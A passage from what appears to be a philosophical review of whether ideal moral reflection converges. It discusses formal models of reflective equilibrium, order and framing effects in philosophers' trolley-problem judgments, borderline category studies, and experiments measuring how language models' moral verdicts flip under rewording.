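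That result probably exaggerates the problem for humanity, because real people do not start from every possible combination of views. Most already agree, for example, that torture for fun is wrong. The model may also make convergence look too easy. Freivogel notes that a realistic moral question could involve more than 100 sentences, which would leave far more room for ties. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) built a different model in which every agent is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, and found it "surprisingly difficult" for a community to converge on a small number of them. Freivogel's agents never talk to each other, but real people might start reflecting again if they learned that they disagreed. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) compare the original model with three variants and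 conclude that the choice between them depends on context.

The simulations do not test Sobel and Loeb's order objection. At each step the model evaluates all the possible theories, or all the possible sets of commitments, at once. It has no sequence of arguments or experiences in which an earlier one could change the effect of a later one. Ties are its only source of path dependence. An agent that took in arguments one at a time could have other sources, so the 23% figure is weak evidence of how often the order of arguments would matter.

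### Whether an endpoint defines the answer or only estimates it

The model's sentences are placeholders such as "p" and "q", apart from worked examples like the trolley case. The simulations can show that a correctly executed procedure has several endpoints, but not which endpoint is true or whether moral truth is anything more than being an endpoint.

Suppose first that the endpoint of ideal reflection defines what is right. If one of Bob's endpoints permits diverting the trolley and another forbids it, and nothing favours either, there may be no determinate answer about diverting it. If both forbid pushing the man, pushing him is still determinately wrong. This resembles supervaluationism, with endpoints in place of precise meanings. But defenders of this view must say which starting points and procedures are admissible. Freivogel's second experiment shows why this matters, since admitting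 every starting point would leave no sentence determinately true.

The other view is that reflection is a fallible way of finding out what is right. There can then be a single right answer even if reflection has several endpoints, just as two careful detectives can build different coherent accounts of a crime that happened in only one way. If Bob's two endpoints contradict each other about the trolley, at least one is wrong. An AI that chose between them by tossing a coin would have at most a 50% chance of being right, even if it had carried out the procedure perfectly. On this view a single endpoint would not prove much either, because someone who starts with false commitments may reach the same false conclusion by every path.

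crazy88 and the co-author use a similar distinction to defend extrapolated volition. A theory that defines what is good for a person has to give a plausible answer in every case. A method that helps an AI find out what is good for people only has to be accurate enough to produce a good outcome, so it can survive some of Sobel's objections. Even a definition may not have to be completely precise, however. If what is good for a person is itself vague, an accurate theory of it should be vague too. In that case a few cases with several endpoints would not refute a full-information account, though widespread disagreement between endpoints would leave it with little to say about what anyone should do.

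The engineers may not need to settle this dispute before improving their test. Breaking ties at random, as in Freivogel's model, cannot alone explain the 20-run example, because the answers were too consistent across identical runs. But an AI that broke ties by a fixed rule, or whose view of each argument depended on the arguments before it, could answer identical questions consistently and still change its answer when the arguments were reordered. The engineers could ask the AI to follow all the acceptable branches and orders and report every endpoint it reached.

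## Experiments with people on order, framing and borderline cases

People's moral answers can also change with the order of the questions. If this happened only to people who had thought little about the questions, ideal reflection might eliminate it. Professional philosophers have thought about some of these questions for years, so testing them is a rough way to check whether more thought makes answers more stable.

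Schwitzgebel's blog post *instability of philosophers judgments* (2011) reports that Jonathan Weinberg and Stephen Stich doubted that philosophers' judgments about imaginary cases were better grounded than other people's, while Timothy Williamson thought they might be. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* describes the "expertise defense", the argument that the results don't apply to experts because almost all the early experiments tested people without philosophical training.

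### Order effects in philosophers

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave moral scenarios in varying order to professional philosophers, other academics and non-academics. Some scenarios were versions of the trolley problem. Others compared a drunk driver who harms nobody with one who kills someone, or snatching a life preserver from a drowning person with failing to offer your own. The order of the scenarios affected judgments by about the same amount in all three groups.

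In *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) then looked for conditions that would reduce the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects, mostly through university departments in the United States. Each participant rated two scenarios in random order. One was always Switch, in which someone diverts a runaway boxcar so that it kills one person instead of five. The other was either Push, in which someone saves the five by pushing a hiker into the boxcar's path, or Drop, in which someone saves them by pulling a lever that drops a person into its path.

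The ratings ran from 1 (extremely good) through 4 (neither good nor bad) to 7 (extremely bad). The effect size in the table is the difference between the two averages, measured in standard deviations.

| Scenario | Average rating when seen first | Average rating when seen second | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |

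On average, people rated Switch slightly good when they saw it first and slightly bad when they saw it second. The table combines philosophers and non-philosophers because Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no difference between the two groups in the size of the order effect, although the study had at least a 95% chance of detecting even a small difference.

Each person rated each scenario only once, so the study has no noise floor like the one in the 20-run example, but it doesn't need one because participants were assigned an order at random. Careless or wavering participants should be about equally common in both groups, and with groups this large, their noise is very unlikely to have produced the difference for Switch. The study shows that some people would have answered differently in the other order, but it can't identify them because nobody rated the same scenario in both orders.

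The order also changed how often participants rated two scenarios the same. When Switch came first, 24% gave Push and Switch the same rating, compared with 45% when Push came first. For Drop and Switch, the figures were 46% and 70%. Participants who had just condemned pushing the hiker apparently tended to rate Switch similarly, while those who had just approved of Switch were less inclined to match that rating by approving of pushing. Trying to be consistent may therefore have caused part of the order effect.

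Half of the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others (a median of 98 seconds on the first scenario, against 49). They were also less likely to rate the two scenarios alike (39% against 54%), so the instructions did affect their answers. But the order effect was not detectably smaller.

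Expertise made no detectable difference either. Of the philosophers, 77% already knew the trolley problem and the principle about killing as a means, 20% claimed expertise on them, and 40% said they had held a stable opinion before the experiment. None of these groups showed a smaller order effect than the other philosophers. Among specialists in ethics, 26% rated the scenarios alike when Switch came first and 56% when it came second, compared with 42% and 52% of the other philosophers. Schwitzgebel and Cushman advise caution about the specialists' larger effect, because it fell just short of statistical significance and was one of many such comparisons they made.

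These results are good reasons to doubt that a little more thought, or a career in philosophy, makes such answers stable. They are much weaker evidence about ideal reflection, which would take more than an extra minute and include learning about one's own order effects. A philosopher who saw both sets of results might well rate all the scenarios again.

Another possibility is that the order was morally relevant. Someone who sees Push first can compare Switch with it, and the comparison is an argument for judging the two alike, since both acts kill one person to save five. Someone who sees Switch first has to judge it without that argument. But philosophers who already knew the trolley problem could make the comparison from the start, and their order effect was no smaller. An experiment could test this explanation further by letting participants revise all their ratings at the end. If the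 two groups then agreed, the order would have mattered only because it delayed a relevant argument.

Order effects would be more troubling if they extended to people's principles, because an AI might use a person's principles to correct that person's judgments about particular cases. The doctrine of double effect holds that it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them. In the 2012 study, 62% of philosophers endorsed it after seeing the scenarios in one order and 46% after seeing them in the other. The 2015 study did not reproduce this result, with 59% endorsing the doctrine when Switch came first and 62% when it came second. Only 66 philosophers took part under conditions close to those of the earlier study, too few to tell whether the original effect was real.

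The 2015 study did find another way that examples could influence principles. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked whether harming someone in person to help others is morally better or worse than doing so less personally. Among philosophers who had seen Drop, 32% said harming in person was better, compared with 22% of those who had seen Push. An AI that asked people for their principles would therefore have to consider which cases they had just thought about.

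### Framing effects

The 2015 study also tested framing, which is a change in how a question describes the same facts. In one scenario, a disease threatens to kill 800 people. Program A would save 200, while Program B has a 1/4 chance of saving all 800 and a 3/4 chance of saving nobody. Another version describes the same programs by how many people will die. A second pair of scenarios involves a nuclear accident that threatens 600 people.

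In the first of these scenarios they saw, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options described deaths, but 32% did when they described people saved. Among non-philosophers, the figures were 83% and 43%. Familiarity with framing effects did not detectably reduce the effect on philosophers.

David Mandel suggests that people might read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "600 people will die" as "at least 600". The safe program would then sound better in the first version and worse in the second, so the participants' choices could be rational. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the same wording should then have had the same effect in the second scenario, where people's choices were closer to an even split. This counts against Mandel's reading but does not rule it out, because some participants might have learned from the first scenario to read the numbers as exact.

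The framing problem is also a poor test of moral error because Program B saves 200 people on average (1/4 × 800), the same number Program A saves for certain. Someone who cares only about the expected number of lives saved therefore has no reason to prefer either program. If they must choose, the wording may break the tie without misleading them about anything that matters to them.

Tie-breaking can't excuse someone with a settled attitude to risk, who should choose the same program under both descriptions. The experimenters could test the tie-breaking explanation by improving one option, for example by letting Program A save 300 people. Anyone who cared only about expected lives would then choose A under either wording. If many people still switched, tie-breaking would be a poor explanation, and the wording would probably be affecting how they felt about risk.

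### Whether these effects make moral intuitions unreliable

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argues that order and framing effects make moral intuitions unreliable. Another philosopher, Joanna Demaree-Cotton, replies that most judgments do not change. Both claims depend on how many people would have answered differently under a different order or framing, and experiments that compare groups can only partly show this.

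In the Push and Switch comparison, the share of people who rated the scenarios alike was 24% in one order and 45% in the other. So at least 21% would probably have compared them differently in the other order. The true share is higher if some people would have changed in the opposite direction, because opposite changes cancel out in the totals. But if it is close to 21%, nearly four in five people would have given the same comparison in either order. In the framing problem, the minimum is 47% for philosophers, so the reply is much weaker there.

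A judgment that does not change may still be wrong. Suppose one of the two disease programs is better, however it is described. If the gamble is better, 79% of philosophers chose correctly under one description and 32% under the other, an average of about 56%. If the safe program is better, the average is about 44%. At best, the philosophers did slightly better than a coin toss. The calculation does not apply if neither program is better, because there was no worse program to choose.

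Experimenters choose trolley and disease scenarios partly because people find them puzzling, so the results don't show how often people's views about torture or theft would change. Demaree-Cotton's reply is therefore more convincing for moral judgment as a whole than for puzzle cases. But people would most want to consult an AI about their extrapolated volition in hard cases.

Other research gives little support to the idea that experts are immune. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis of framing studies, which found that the type of participant made no significant difference to the size of the effect. In a later experiment by Reyna and colleagues, intelligence analysts were more susceptible to the disease framing than college students. Philosophers did better than others on short mathematics problems with a tempting wrong answer, so general reasoning skill may not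 carry over to these scenarios.

Two further studies found that irrelevant factors influenced philosophers about as much as they influenced other people, but in a different direction. One factor was whether the participant was the actor or an observer in the story, and the other was a smell of disinfectant. If the direction of a bias can differ between groups, an AI could not remove it by applying the same correction to everyone.

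Schwitzgebel and Cushman were surprised by their results, but they still would not expect Judith Jarvis Thomson, a philosopher known for her work on the trolley problem, to rate Push and Switch alike in one order and differently in the other. Some people may well have views that firm. But the participants who claimed a stable opinion were no steadier as a group than the others, so asking people whether their views are settled is not a good way to identify those people.

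### Borderline furniture, sports and colours

Psychologists have also asked people to repeat judgments about ordinary categories, which shows whether individuals change their minds. In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) had 30 students decide in two sessions whether each of 540 things belonged to a category. The students were consistent about clear members, such as a chair as furniture, and about unrelated things, such as a cucumber as furniture. They often changed their answers about intermediate cases such as bookends. The textbook chapter *Nature of Categories* reports that up to 22% of answers about borderline cases changed between sessions two weeks apart.

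The students also disagreed with each other most about the intermediate cases. McCloskey and Glucksberg concluded that everyday categories have no clear boundaries. Their results fit that conclusion, but also fit a sharp boundary that people locate with some error, because small errors would mostly change answers about cases near the boundary.

Asking people the same question again can at least separate wavering from disagreement. In the second of Hampton and colleagues' experiments, 58% of the answers to whether chess is a sport were "no", and students gave the same answer two weeks later 83% of the time. If they had answered at random with those odds each time, only about 51% of the answers would have matched (0.58² + 0.42²). So much of the split came from lasting differences between students. A single survey of philosophers cannot separate the two, since a group that divides 58 to 42 may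 contain people with firm opposing views or people who are all undecided.

Order affects judgments about borderline colours too. Raffman (2017) discusses an experiment in which only the order of the colour samples varied. Participants called some samples between blue and green "blue" in one order and "green" in the reverse order. They could also answer with a question mark, but when they started using it also depended on the order.

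Raffman suggests that vague words could not apply to something that changes continuously, as colour does, without such order effects. For example, someone naming a long series of samples from blue to green has to change their answer somewhere, and if everyone always changed at the same sample, "blue" would in practice have a sharp boundary. She also concludes that colours cannot be physical or otherwise objective if they are what our vague colour words name.

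A parallel argument about "permissible" would challenge moral realism. But order can also influence judgments about a precise property. Suppose people have to judge whether a parcel weighs more than a kilogram by lifting it. They may say no after lifting heavy parcels and yes after lifting light ones, although scales would settle the question. An epistemicist could likewise say that each sample between blue and green either is blue or isn't, although nobody has an instrument that would settle which. Raffman's conclusion therefore depends on her explanation of the order effects, not just on their existence.

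### What a "not sure" option can reveal

In the first experiment by Hampton and colleagues, students who had to choose between "true" and "false" were equally consistent about facts and categories. Offering a "not 100% sure" option improved consistency only for facts.

Hampton and colleagues attribute the difference to what people find in memory. If you have no idea whether Starbucks took its name from a character in *Moby-Dick*, you will probably have no idea next week either. If you must answer true or false, you guess, and your guess may change from one week to the next. If "not sure" is also an option, you can choose it both times. But you know plenty about olives that bears on whether they are fruit. You weigh this knowledge again each time you are asked, and the result may be different.

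This design is more useful than simply counting how often answers flip for separating ignorance from vagueness. It keeps the questions the same but changes the response format, so that people who know they are ignorant can stop guessing. Three further experiments checked the result. The second had 62 students judge 132 possible members of six categories, with two weeks between tests. The third had 44 students judge facts, aspirations and personal beliefs.

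Three options give people more ways to change an answer, so a simple comparison would be unfair. Hampton and colleagues therefore measured how consistently students were sure that a statement was true and how consistently they were sure that it was false, then averaged the two. The table's figures for the third experiment are approximations calculated from its published percentages.

| Statements | Consistency with two options | Consistency with three options |
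|---|---|---|
| Facts, first experiment | 82% | 90% |
| Facts, third experiment | 81% | 92% |
| Categories, first experiment | 82% | 81% |
| Categories, second experiment | 83% | 84% |
| Students' own lives, first experiment | 88% | 86% |
| Personal beliefs, third experiment | 91% | 88% |

In the fourth experiment, 40 students judged statements on a single four-answer scale, from "100% sure it's true" through two "probably" answers to "100% sure it's false". For facts, the students were steadier about whether they were certain than about whether a statement was true or false. For categories and for likes and dislikes, there was no such difference. This makes it less likely that the earlier results came from an accidental difference between the groups.

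A third option can reduce outright contradictions without improving consistency in this sense. In the second experiment, 16% of the two-option answers changed from yes to no or from no to yes. With "maybe" available, only 6% changed from a definite yes to a definite no or the reverse. This is to be expected if "maybe" lies between two unsteady boundaries, because an answer has to cross both to reverse. So if an AI contradicted itself less often after engineers added "indeterminate" as an option, that would not show it had learned to recognise indeterminate questions. The engineers would also have to check whether it gave that answer to the same questions each time. The students repeated only 54% of their "maybe" answers about categories, but 91% of their "not sure" answers about facts in the third experiment.

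Hampton and colleagues found that the boundary of "definitely a fruit" was no steadier than the boundary of "fruit". They argue that this counts against one version of supervaluationism, a theory of vagueness, because that version requires the edges of the borderline region to be less vague than the original word. The finding also fits the idea that "borderline case" has borderline cases of its own, though the experiments measured only people's judgments.

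### What the design assumes

The third option did not make students more consistent about statements on their own lives, such as "I have seen two traffic accidents in one day". Such a statement is true or false and, unlike "an olive is a fruit", does not depend on a vague boundary. Hampton and colleagues suggest that people treat the lack of a memory as evidence that the event did not happen, so they rarely settle on "not sure". If a third option fails to make answers more consistent, that therefore does not show that the question has no answer. It may mean only that people always find something to weigh, as they also would in a close moral case.

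An improvement in consistency is ambiguous too. People who reliably recognised borderline cases could answer "not sure" about the same ones every time, so the third option would make them more consistent even on a vague question. An improvement is therefore a sign of ignorance only if people do not reliably recognise borderline cases. That seems to hold for students judging fruit and sports, but a philosopher who has studied the amputation series might say "not sure" about 700 lives every week.

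The design also assumes that people neither learn anything relevant between the tests nor repeat answers they remember. In the first experiment, only two of the 32 students had looked up or discussed any answers. Another 13 had tried to recall their earlier answers, but this made no significant difference to the results.

### Moral questions in the same design

The third experiment was close to a moral version of the test, since about two-thirds of its 30 belief statements made a moral or political judgment, for example that abortion is acceptable, that animal testing is wrong or that lying can be justified. The rest were religious claims, such as that heaven and hell exist, and a few claims about society. Students' answers to the 30 statements were slightly less consistent when they had the third option, though the difference could easily be chance.

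This is limited evidence that moral questions behave like vague categories. Students with only two options already repeated 91% of their answers about beliefs, compared with 81% for facts, so beliefs had less room for improvement. Hampton and colleagues are also less confident about beliefs than about categories, because they chose the statements informally and tested beliefs only once.

The published percentages give a different impression if we consider only whether students were sure, ignoring whether they thought a statement true or false. For 86% of the belief statements, and the same share of the factual ones, students were either sure in both sessions or unsure in both. If their certainty in the two sessions had been unrelated, the figures would have been about 57% for beliefs and 55% for facts. For categories in the second experiment, the figure was 79%, against about 67% expected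 by chance. By this rough measure, being unsure about a belief was almost as stable as being unsure about a fact, and more stable than being unsure about a category.

The religious statements may account for some of this steadiness. An agnostic would say "not sure" about heaven and hell every week, because they think there is an answer but do not know it. The published percentages combine all 30 statements, so we cannot tell whether students were equally steady in their doubts about abortion or animal testing.

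Hampton and colleagues predict that people would consistently answer "not sure" about the ethics of an unfamiliar practice, such as Finland's whaling policy. Most people know nothing about such a policy, so they would have nothing to weigh. Their uncertainty would come from ignorance of the facts, and it would not show whether the moral question has an answer once people know the facts.

A better moral version could use this prediction. It would include questions with missing facts, clear cases, and cases from the middle of a series such as the amputations, with all the relevant facts supplied. It would also replace "not sure" with two options, "there is an answer but I don't know it" and "there is no definite answer". If people consistently chose the first option when facts were missing and the second in the middle of the series, they would be distinguishing ignorance from indeterminacy,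 which the students were never asked to do. An epistemicist could still reply that their answers about the series were consistent but false.

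## Rewording tests on language models

Experimenters can ask a language model the same moral question hundreds of times without its earlier answers affecting later ones. They can give the same model both versions of a question and also measure how much its answers vary when the wording stays the same. Schwitzgebel and Cushman could not do this with philosophers who rated each scenario once.

These tests record the models' own verdicts, not extrapolated volitions, but the flips can show how well each explanation of a flip holds up when experimenters control the wording. Each result applies only to the models tested, most of which date from 2024 and 2025.

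### Everyday disputes

In the study of Reddit disputes, van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B to judge edited posts, and collected about 129,000 verdicts. The models came out in 2024 and early 2025. A model could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or ask for more information.

| Model | Noise floor | Flips after surface edits | Flips after retelling the story |
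|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% |

Surface flips were not mostly noise in every model, although Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat them that way. GPT-4.1's flip rate after surface edits was almost twice its noise floor, the rate at which three identical runs fail to agree, and that floor exaggerates the noise. If a model wavers between two verdicts on a post, a fourth identical run will differ from the majority of the first three at most two-thirds as often as those three fail to agree. The noise comparable to the surface flips is therefore at most 2.6% for GPT-4.1, 4.1% for Claude, 6.5% for Qwen and 8.9% for DeepSeek. Surface edits thus seem to have had a real effect on GPT-4.1 and Claude, perhaps a small one on Qwen, and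 no detectable one on DeepSeek.

Six other edits, which added a sentence meant to sway the verdict, flipped 10.8% of verdicts. In one post, a man whose girlfriend gets severe anxiety from caffeine questions her decision to drink tea. Three of the four models blamed no one. When the edit replaced his closing question about whether he was in the wrong with a statement that he didn't think he had done anything wrong, three models blamed him. He acted the same way in both versions, but his certainty could be a reason to see him as overbearing. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept that such flips may be proper responses to new information.

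### Whether the narrator's viewpoint matters

The 24.3% in the last column combines the results of two ways of retelling a post. One turned the post into a neutral third-person account of "the main person" and flipped 27.3% of verdicts. The other kept the first person, removed all references to Reddit and ended with a question such as "Am I at fault?" It still flipped 21.3%.

The instructions changed along with the stories. The models judged the original posts using the forum's own labels, which classify the narrator as "the asshole" or not, and the retold posts using labels such as "at fault". The labels had similar definitions, but someone who makes an honest mistake may be at fault without being an asshole. The flips are far too common to be noise, but the new labels may have caused many of them. The six-point gap between the two retellings is probably a better guide to the effect of viewpoint,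 though their instructions also differed a little. Experimenters could separate the causes by giving models the original posts with the new labels and the retold posts with the old ones.

Even if a change of viewpoint alone changed a model's verdict, that would not clearly be an error. Whether a man was wrong to nag his girlfriend about her tea does not depend on who tells the story, but the reader's evidence about what happened does. A post is one party's testimony, and a careful reader allows for the narrator's wish to look good. A neutral account presents the narrator's claims as established facts.

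This defence predicts that retelling will help narrators by making their claims more credible. But among the flips that changed whether the narrator was to blame, 1,852 went against the narrator and 1,254 went in the narrator's favour. Models may instead have sided with narrators who spoke to them directly, and stopped doing so when the story no longer came from the narrator. These counts are weak evidence for that explanation, because the original verdicts cleared most narrators, which left more verdicts that could change against a narrator than in a narrator's favour.

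A better test presents the same quarrel twice, told once by each party. A model that sides with both narrators cannot be basing its verdict on the facts the two accounts share. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found that their model sided with both narrators in 45.3% of cases. Training it for consistency barely changed this figure (44.0%), although it more than halved how often the model changed its answer when the options were reversed.

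Retelling a post can also alter its facts. In one example from van Nuenen and Sachdeva, "my ex" became "their partner" in a dispute about a chair that one person had given the other. Two reviewers checked 100 edited posts and found the core conflict intact in all of them, but the published percentages imply that in 26 of the posts at least one reviewer found an unintended change. The sample covered every kind of edit, so the share among retold posts may differ.

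Some changes to a dilemma should affect the verdict. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) edited dilemmas in three ways that psychologists know to influence people. They spelled out the benefits of breaking a moral rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with the reader's family. They tested 22 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, and averaged each answer over several question formats and both orders of the options. Most of the shifts made a model 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. In a survey of 132 people, the same edits moved answers by 8 to 12 points.

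A family tie may well create a duty that nobody owes to a stranger. A mention of "terrified screams" is harder to defend as morally relevant if the reader already knew that the victims were suffering. Survey respondents reacted to both, but people also react to the order of questions, so their reactions don't settle which of the two matters morally. Before we can count flips under a change of viewpoint as errors, we need an argument that the change is morally irrelevant.

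### Changing the instructions

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva took 100 unedited posts and moved the same instructions from the user's message to the system message, a separate place for standing instructions. This change adds no information about the dispute in a post, so it is easier to call irrelevant. It flipped 22.5% of verdicts overall, with rates from 11% for Claude to 39% for GPT-4.1.

As in the 20-run example, random error cannot explain GPT-4.1's flips, because its noise floor was only 3.9%. Nothing in the dispute changed to justify them either. The model was most likely responding systematically to where the instructions appeared, though the posts may have been open enough for such a small influence to decide the verdict.

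When the prompt asked for an explanation before the verdict, 22.8% of verdicts flipped. These flips are less clearly errors, because a model that explains first may reason better, and some flips may have corrected a wrong verdict.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that changing the instructions affects verdicts more than any edit to the story does. However, they tested the instructions on posts chosen so that each of the four main verdicts was equally common. In the full collection, 55.6% of verdicts blamed the other party, and these were the least likely to flip. Any change would therefore have flipped a larger share of verdicts among the chosen posts than in the full collection, so the 22.5% flip rate for changed instructions is not comparable with the 7.5% for surface edits.

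When the models received only the story and no instructions, 55.0% of verdicts changed, and the share that blamed the narrator fell from 38.2% under the usual instructions to 9.2%. These figures, like the 21.0% of replies without a verdict, depend on the model that sorted the free text. In a check of 59 replies, its labels matched those of two human raters only 48% and 56% of the time. It also found no verdict in 40% of the replies, while the raters found none in 15% to 19%, so the 21.0% is probably too high. A reply without a verdict also doesn't mean that the question has no answer, since most people who advise a friend on how to apologise don't first say who was to blame.

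More reasoning did little to reduce this sensitivity. Four models that reason at length before answering (o3-mini, DeepSeek R1, QwQ-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking) still changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the instructions changed. The fairest comparison is between versions of the same model. Claude gave the same verdict under all three sets of instructions on 69.2% of posts with extended thinking and 67.8% without it. For DeepSeek, the figures were 61.3% and 58.6%. Philosophers who took twice as long over the trolley problem showed a similar lack of improvement.

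### Whether fragile verdicts reveal ambiguous cases

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that fragile verdicts reveal genuine moral ambiguity. Part of their case is that models flipped more on posts where they were already inconsistent. To measure this, they asked each model about 200 unedited posts 15 times and calculated the normalized entropy of its verdicts:

entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p₅ ln p₅) / ln 5

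Here p₁ to p₅ are the shares of runs that gave each of the five verdicts, and a verdict that never occurs adds nothing. The entropy is 0 if all the runs agree and 1 if they are spread evenly over the five verdicts. A split of 14 to 1 between two verdicts gives about 0.15, and a split of 10 to 5 gives about 0.40. Entropy is more informative than the noise floor, in which each post counts as either consistent or inconsistent. GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model, with an average entropy of 0.043, and DeepSeek was the least consistent, with 0.157.

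The correlation between a post's entropy and its flip rate ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured flips against one run and entropy from the other 14. In their abstract, they give higher correlations, from 0.37 to 0.71, but do not explain the difference there. The lower figures are safer, because a random error in a run used for both measures would raise both and so inflate the correlation.

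Even the lower correlations may mostly reflect noise. According to van Nuenen and Sachdeva's fitted curves, a verdict with an entropy of 0.4 flips between 35% and 55% of the time after an edit. But a model whose verdicts split 10 to 5 has about that entropy, and two identical runs of it would disagree 44% of the time (2 × 2/3 × 1/3), so the edits may have had no effect on such posts. At an entropy of 0.05, identical runs would disagree only about 3% of the time, while the curves predict flips in 15% to 25% of cases. On these rough figures, the edits had the most effect where verdicts had seemed stable, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they work mainly by tipping ambiguous cases.

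The other part of the case is that some verdicts flipped more often than others. Verdicts that blamed no one flipped 54.0% of the time and verdicts that blamed everyone 50.6%, compared with 29.8% for those that blamed the narrator and 8.9% for those that blamed the other party. This ranking may be right, but the exact figures are doubtful. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva elsewhere give 30.2% for verdicts that blamed no one, and the four rates together imply that at least 18% of all verdicts flipped, whereas the reported total for edits to the posts is 12.4%.

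Rare verdicts could flip more often than common ones even if every dispute had a determinate answer. Suppose that in 900 of 1,000 disputes the other party is at fault, and in the remaining 100 no one is. Each wording leads a model to the wrong verdict in a random 10% of cases. With the original wording, the model blames no one in 180 disputes, 90 correctly and 90 by mistake. A new wording reverses 9 of the correct verdicts and 81 of the mistaken ones, so half of the 180 flip. Only 90 of the 820 verdicts that blame the other party flip, or 11%. The published rates are close to these.

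Two of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's findings fit this explanation. Flips mostly moved towards blaming the other party, the most common verdict. On posts where at least one model flipped, agreement between the models rose by 1.8 percentage points, because in many flips a model that had disagreed with the others switched to the majority view. The rise is small, but we would have no reason to expect one from ambiguity alone.

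Results from the reasoning models are better evidence that the stability of a verdict depends partly on the post itself. When one of these models rechecked its conclusion on a post, the others did so 85.2% of the time. Posts that prompted rechecking under all three sets of instructions received the same verdict each time in 37.9% of cases, compared with 76.2% for posts that never prompted it. The same disputes therefore seem to be hard for several models.

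A hard dispute may still have a determinate answer. It may be a close call, which also produces flips in the threshold model, or the narrator may have left out facts that would settle it. The forum's readers also give verdicts, so experimenters could check whether models flip most often on the disputes that divide readers. Disagreement among readers would measure difficulty independently of the models, but it would not distinguish a close call from a question with no answer.

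### "Should" and "should not"

Elkins and Chun (2026), in *When Prohibitions Become Permissions*, used a simpler change that leaves the story untouched. They gave 16 models from 2024 and 2025 14 dilemmas with no obvious answer. In one, a repairman cannot afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just worked in a store that would be easy to rob. The models had to agree or disagree that he should rob the store or, in separate runs, that he should not. Each model answered each version 30 times.

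If a model agrees 60% of the time that a man should rob a store, it should agree about 40% of the time that he should not, so that the two rates add up to 100%. Elkins and Chun counted disagreement with "should not" as apparent endorsement of the robbery.

| Models | Agreed with "should" | Agreed with "should not" | Sum | Apparent endorsement under "should not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four small open-weight models | 24% | 23% | 47% | 77% |
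| Eight US commercial models | 25% | 66% | 91% | 34% |
| Four Chinese models | 37% | 79% | 116% | 21% |

The small models, whose weights anyone can download, appeared to endorse the acts 24% of the time when the statement used "should" and 77% when it used "should not", because they disagreed with each statement about three-quarters of the time. Noise cannot explain this. Random answers would bring agreement with each statement closer to 50%, and each of the small models' rates is based on well over a thousand answers.

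Elkins and Chun also set the temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness in a model's word choice. The effect of the wording grew. They did this with seven commercial models and none of the small ones, and they trust only the direction of the change because they used an older measure.

This is stronger evidence of error than flips between retold stories. Nobody has to know whether the repairman should rob the store to see that a model's answers are inconsistent. The facts, the narrator and the moral considerations stay the same, so no morally relevant difference can justify the inconsistency.

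Elkins and Chun concede one gap in the argument. A judge can coherently reject both statements by holding that an act is permissible but not required. Someone who thinks the dilemma has no determinate answer might also reject both, because neither is determinately true. If a model can only answer "agree" or "disagree", rejecting both may be the closest it can come to answering "indeterminate".

The models' explanations give little support to either excuse. Two annotators read 198 answers from across the groups, along with the reasons that followed them. Only one answer treated the act as permissible but not required, and 12 were uncertain or said that it depended. The small models gave reasons for the opposite decision in 21 of their 66 answers. They seem to have been confused about what they were agreeing with, rather than seeing the dilemmas as open questions.

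Their moral views may have been more stable than their answers. The instructions did not explain what "agree" and "disagree" applied to, so a model that opposed the robbery might answer "disagree" to the statement that he should not rob the store. The annotators found that 39 of 102 apparent endorsements were not real, and in 25 of these the model's reasons opposed the act. After Elkins and Chun corrected for this, the models as a whole endorsed the acts 34% of the time under "should" and 26% under "should not". The small models certainly made errors, but many were probably errors in reporting a view. However, the models gave their reasons after their decisions, so the reasons may not reveal what produced the decisions.

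Agreeing with both statements is harder to defend, because the act cannot be optional if both are true. In the medical dilemmas, commercial models agreed with "should" 41% of the time and with "should not" 93%. The group averages hide such cases because errors in opposite directions cancel out. In the robbery dilemma, the US models agreed with "should" 40% of the time and with "should not" only 2%, although their rates across all the dilemmas add up to 91%.

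None of this shows that the dilemmas have determinate answers, because a model that handles "not" badly would give mismatched answers either way. Elkins and Chun chose hard dilemmas, so their results do not show how often the models would fail on clear ones. The engineers in the 20-run example could apply the test to control questions, for instance by asking whether a driver should stop to help someone he has just hit, and then whether he should not. If their AI said yes to both, its changing answers about the policy would be poor evidence that the policy question was open.

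Reasoning seems to have helped more here than with the Reddit disputes. Elkins and Chun measured the gap between a model's highest and lowest rates of apparent endorsement across four phrasings, two of which also mentioned the goal of the act. The gap was 47 percentage points for Grok 4.1 without reasoning and 20 with it. A sentence with "not" has a definite meaning, so reasoning could help a model work it out even if it does not help the model apportion blame. But this is only one pair of models, and the margins of error overlap.

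### Models released in 2026

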